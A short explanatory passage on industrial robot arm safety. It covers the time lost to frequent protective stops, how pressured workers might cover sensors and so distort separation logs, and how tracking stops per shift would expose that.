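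Frequent stops can cause trouble too. If an arm stops 200 times in a shift because people walk past, and each stop takes 20 seconds, the owner loses more than an hour of work. Workers under pressure to meet a target may then cover a sensor or move the boundary of the monitored area. The separation log would then look better, because the robot would no longer detect the people next to it. An owner who also tracks protective stops per shift would notice the sudden drop and could check the sensors.
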